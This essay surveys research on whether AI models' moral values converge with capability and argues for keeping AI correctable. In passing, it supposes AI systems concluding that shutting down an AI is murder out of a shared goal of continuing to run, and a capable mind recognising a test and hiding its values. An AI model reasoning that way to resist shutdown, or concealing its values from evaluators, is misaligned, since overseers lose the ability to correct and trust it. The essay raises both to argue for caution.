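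If two models are each within a distance *D* of the human average, they can't be more than 2*D* apart. Models that get better at matching people will therefore tend to resemble one another, whether or not their judgments reflect any moral truth. Takemoto leaves open whether the larger models are converging on one set of values or just becoming more consistent.

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked models to rate how wrong the behavior was in 116 short scenes, such as a student copying a classmate's answers. The larger and more capable models from each company were further from the average American ratings. They gave more weight to care, fairness and liberty, and less to loyalty and authority.

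Models from the same company also tended to resemble one another, which suggests that each company's training had an influence. That makes it harder to argue for convergence by saying that these models had outgrown human loyalties, and Kirgis calls the results preliminary. The two studies used different questions and compared the models with different groups of people, so both could be right. Together, they don't show that models move consistently towards human values as they become more capable, let alone towards values that every advanced mind would share.

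If a model has grasped a moral truth, it should also give the same answer in every language it understands well. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 models and found that larger ones tended to score better on moral reasoning, but size did not systematically reduce the gaps between languages. In one model family, the larger models improved most in Arabic and Hindi, so some of the gaps may reflect poor command of a language rather than a difference in values.

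### Free parameters and blind raters

Researchers could ask advanced minds how many days of mild headache one person should accept to spare another a day of agony, or how to divide 100 units of resources between preventing suffering and creating happiness. Asking only whether suffering is bad would tell researchers little. If minds from separate lineages settled on similar numbers for similar reasons, that would be strong evidence of convergence. If they reasoned carefully and their answers still spanned the whole range, the numbers would probably be free parameters that reasoning doesn't determine.

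The questions should also describe particular cases, since *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence of gaps between models' abstract principles and their concrete judgements. Researchers should word each question in several ways. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) describes a way to measure how consistently a model chooses the same action when the wording changes.

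The form of the answer can matter as much as the wording. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2026) found only a weak correlation between the values that five fairly small models expressed in short answers and those they expressed in long ones. If a model's short and long answers disagree, a matching short answer from another model is weak evidence that the two share a value.

Comparing long answers requires human judges. Yakura and colleagues developed a scale that could be adapted for this. They used it to score people's predictions of what a model would say, giving 5 points to a prediction that took the same side as the model for substantially the same reason, 3 if it took the same side for a different reason, and 1 if it took the opposite side. When three people tried the scale on 60 predictions, they agreed exactly on 58 per cent and were never more than one point apart.

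In a convergence test, the raters should not know which system wrote an answer or which result the researchers hope for. They could also try to guess each answer's lineage. If two lineages were equally common and the raters guessed correctly 90 per cent of the time, the answers would still differ in some way. The difference might only be in style, so someone should first rewrite all the answers in plain language. The raters should come from several cultures, because people who share one set of moral categories could miss a difference that others would notice.

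### Conclusions that go against training

A mystic's heresy is some evidence that the experience did not come entirely from the mystic's religion, though heresies can have other causes. The AI counterpart would be a system that reasons its way to a moral conclusion its training opposed. Researchers could choose 20 moral beliefs that the training of several separate lineages supports, then ask each lineage to examine them, without rewarding it for keeping or rejecting any. If three lineages each rejected one belief at random, the chance that all three would reject the same one is 1 in 400. A shared rejection would therefore be striking, especially if people who had held the belief found the reasons convincing. It would count against convergence if the lineages kept all 20 beliefs or each rejected a different one.

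A shared heresy could have other causes. Several AI systems might all conclude that shutting down an AI is murder because they all have the goal of continuing to run. They could also make the same mistake, as models often do on multiple-choice tests. The researchers would need to check whether systems with nothing to gain from the conclusion also reach it.

*preliminary evidence for value convergence in ai models* describes a small experiment designed to get past models' training. Its author asked models whether a mining company should enslave an invented alien species, telling them to reason from first principles and not appeal to any existing consensus. Llama 3.1 8B, the least capable, clearly rejected the plan in 10 of 20 trials, and Qwen 3 32B did so in 16. GPT-OSS 120B, ranked as the most capable, refused to take part in any of its 20.

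The rise from 10 to 16 is suggestive, but a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if both models were equally likely to reject the plan. The author also classified the answers alone. More importantly, human writing is full of arguments against slavery, and a model can apply them to aliens as easily as to people. The author acknowledges that post-training may have influenced the results and suggests repeating the test on models without it.

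Models may have learned moral views even before post-training. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) looked for an internally coherent set of answers without using human labels, and concluded that models already have some capacity for moral reasoning at that stage. But these models were trained on a great deal of moral argument, so we would expect to find human views in them. The evidence for convergence would be stronger if coherence led models trained on different texts to depart from human opinion in the same way.

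### Minds beyond the reach of these tests

Researchers cannot yet test minds far more capable than today's. Even if models' values steadily converged over the range of capability that researchers can study, the trend might stop or reverse beyond it. A growing child gets closer to its parents' height, but if it keeps growing after reaching that height, the gap widens again. A far more capable mind might also recognise a test and hide its values, or give reasons that no human rater could judge.

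No present test can examine an advanced mind with no human ancestry. A model trained on Classical Chinese texts and one trained on Victorian English texts would learn from different cultures, but both would learn from humans. Engineers could let simple agents evolve in a simulated world without any human text, but they would still choose the world and the conditions for survival. If the agents came to cooperate, it might be because the engineers had designed a world that favored cooperation.

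### Planning before the results are in

People will have to decide how to build and govern powerful AI before they can run most of these tests. Some would rely on convergence, including those who think superintelligence will be benevolent by nature. In their essay for the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill write that if everyone with power would come to understand what is good and want to bring it about, even a global dictator might well create an excellent future. They were surprised by how many readers of their drafts held this view. Most people would not hand the world to a dictator for this reason, which suggests they do not trust convergence that far.

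A planner can compare the cost of precautions with the loss they might prevent. Suppose the convergence claim has a probability *p* of being true, *L* is the loss if we rely on it and it is false, and *C* is the cost of precautions that would prevent that loss. Precautions are worth taking if:

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *C*

If the precautions require giving up 1 per cent of what we stand to lose without them, they are worth taking unless the claim is at least 99 per cent likely to be true. The existing evidence doesn't justify nearly that much confidence. If the precautions worked only half the time, they would still be worth taking at any probability below 98 per cent.

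Believers can reply that if an AI's values would have turned out better than ours, controlling it too tightly might do harm by preserving our mistakes. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues worry that AI will reinforce a society's existing values and so make its moral errors permanent. They propose that AI systems learn from past moral progress. This could help with errors similar to ones people have already corrected, but someone has to decide which past changes were progress.

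This is a good reason to avoid permanent decisions, but not a good reason to let an AI work out its own values unsupervised. *People Can Start Investigating AI Value Reflection and Systematization* warns that an AI could begin with good values and lose them by making them simpler and more consistent. For example, it might replace rules against stealing and cheating on one's spouse with a single rule against harming people, which would allow a theft that did no harm. Researchers can study such changes now, in systems too weak to do much damage.

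Advanced AI might eventually make the convergence claim much easier to test. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that each person could run billions of simulated reflections, from different starting points and with different methods. But they note that politicians usually choose advisers who share their general outlook, and people may similarly choose AI advisers that never question their basic values. So a planner can't assume that convergence under ideal reflection would lead to convergence in practice.

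The cautious course is to give AI systems values that people can examine and defend, keep the ability to correct those systems, and put off irreversible decisions. Developers could also record which models learned from which, and keep some lineages separate by training those models without help from others. This would cost little compared with building the largest models. It needs to start before every model has learned from every other, because after that their agreement will be much harder to interpret.
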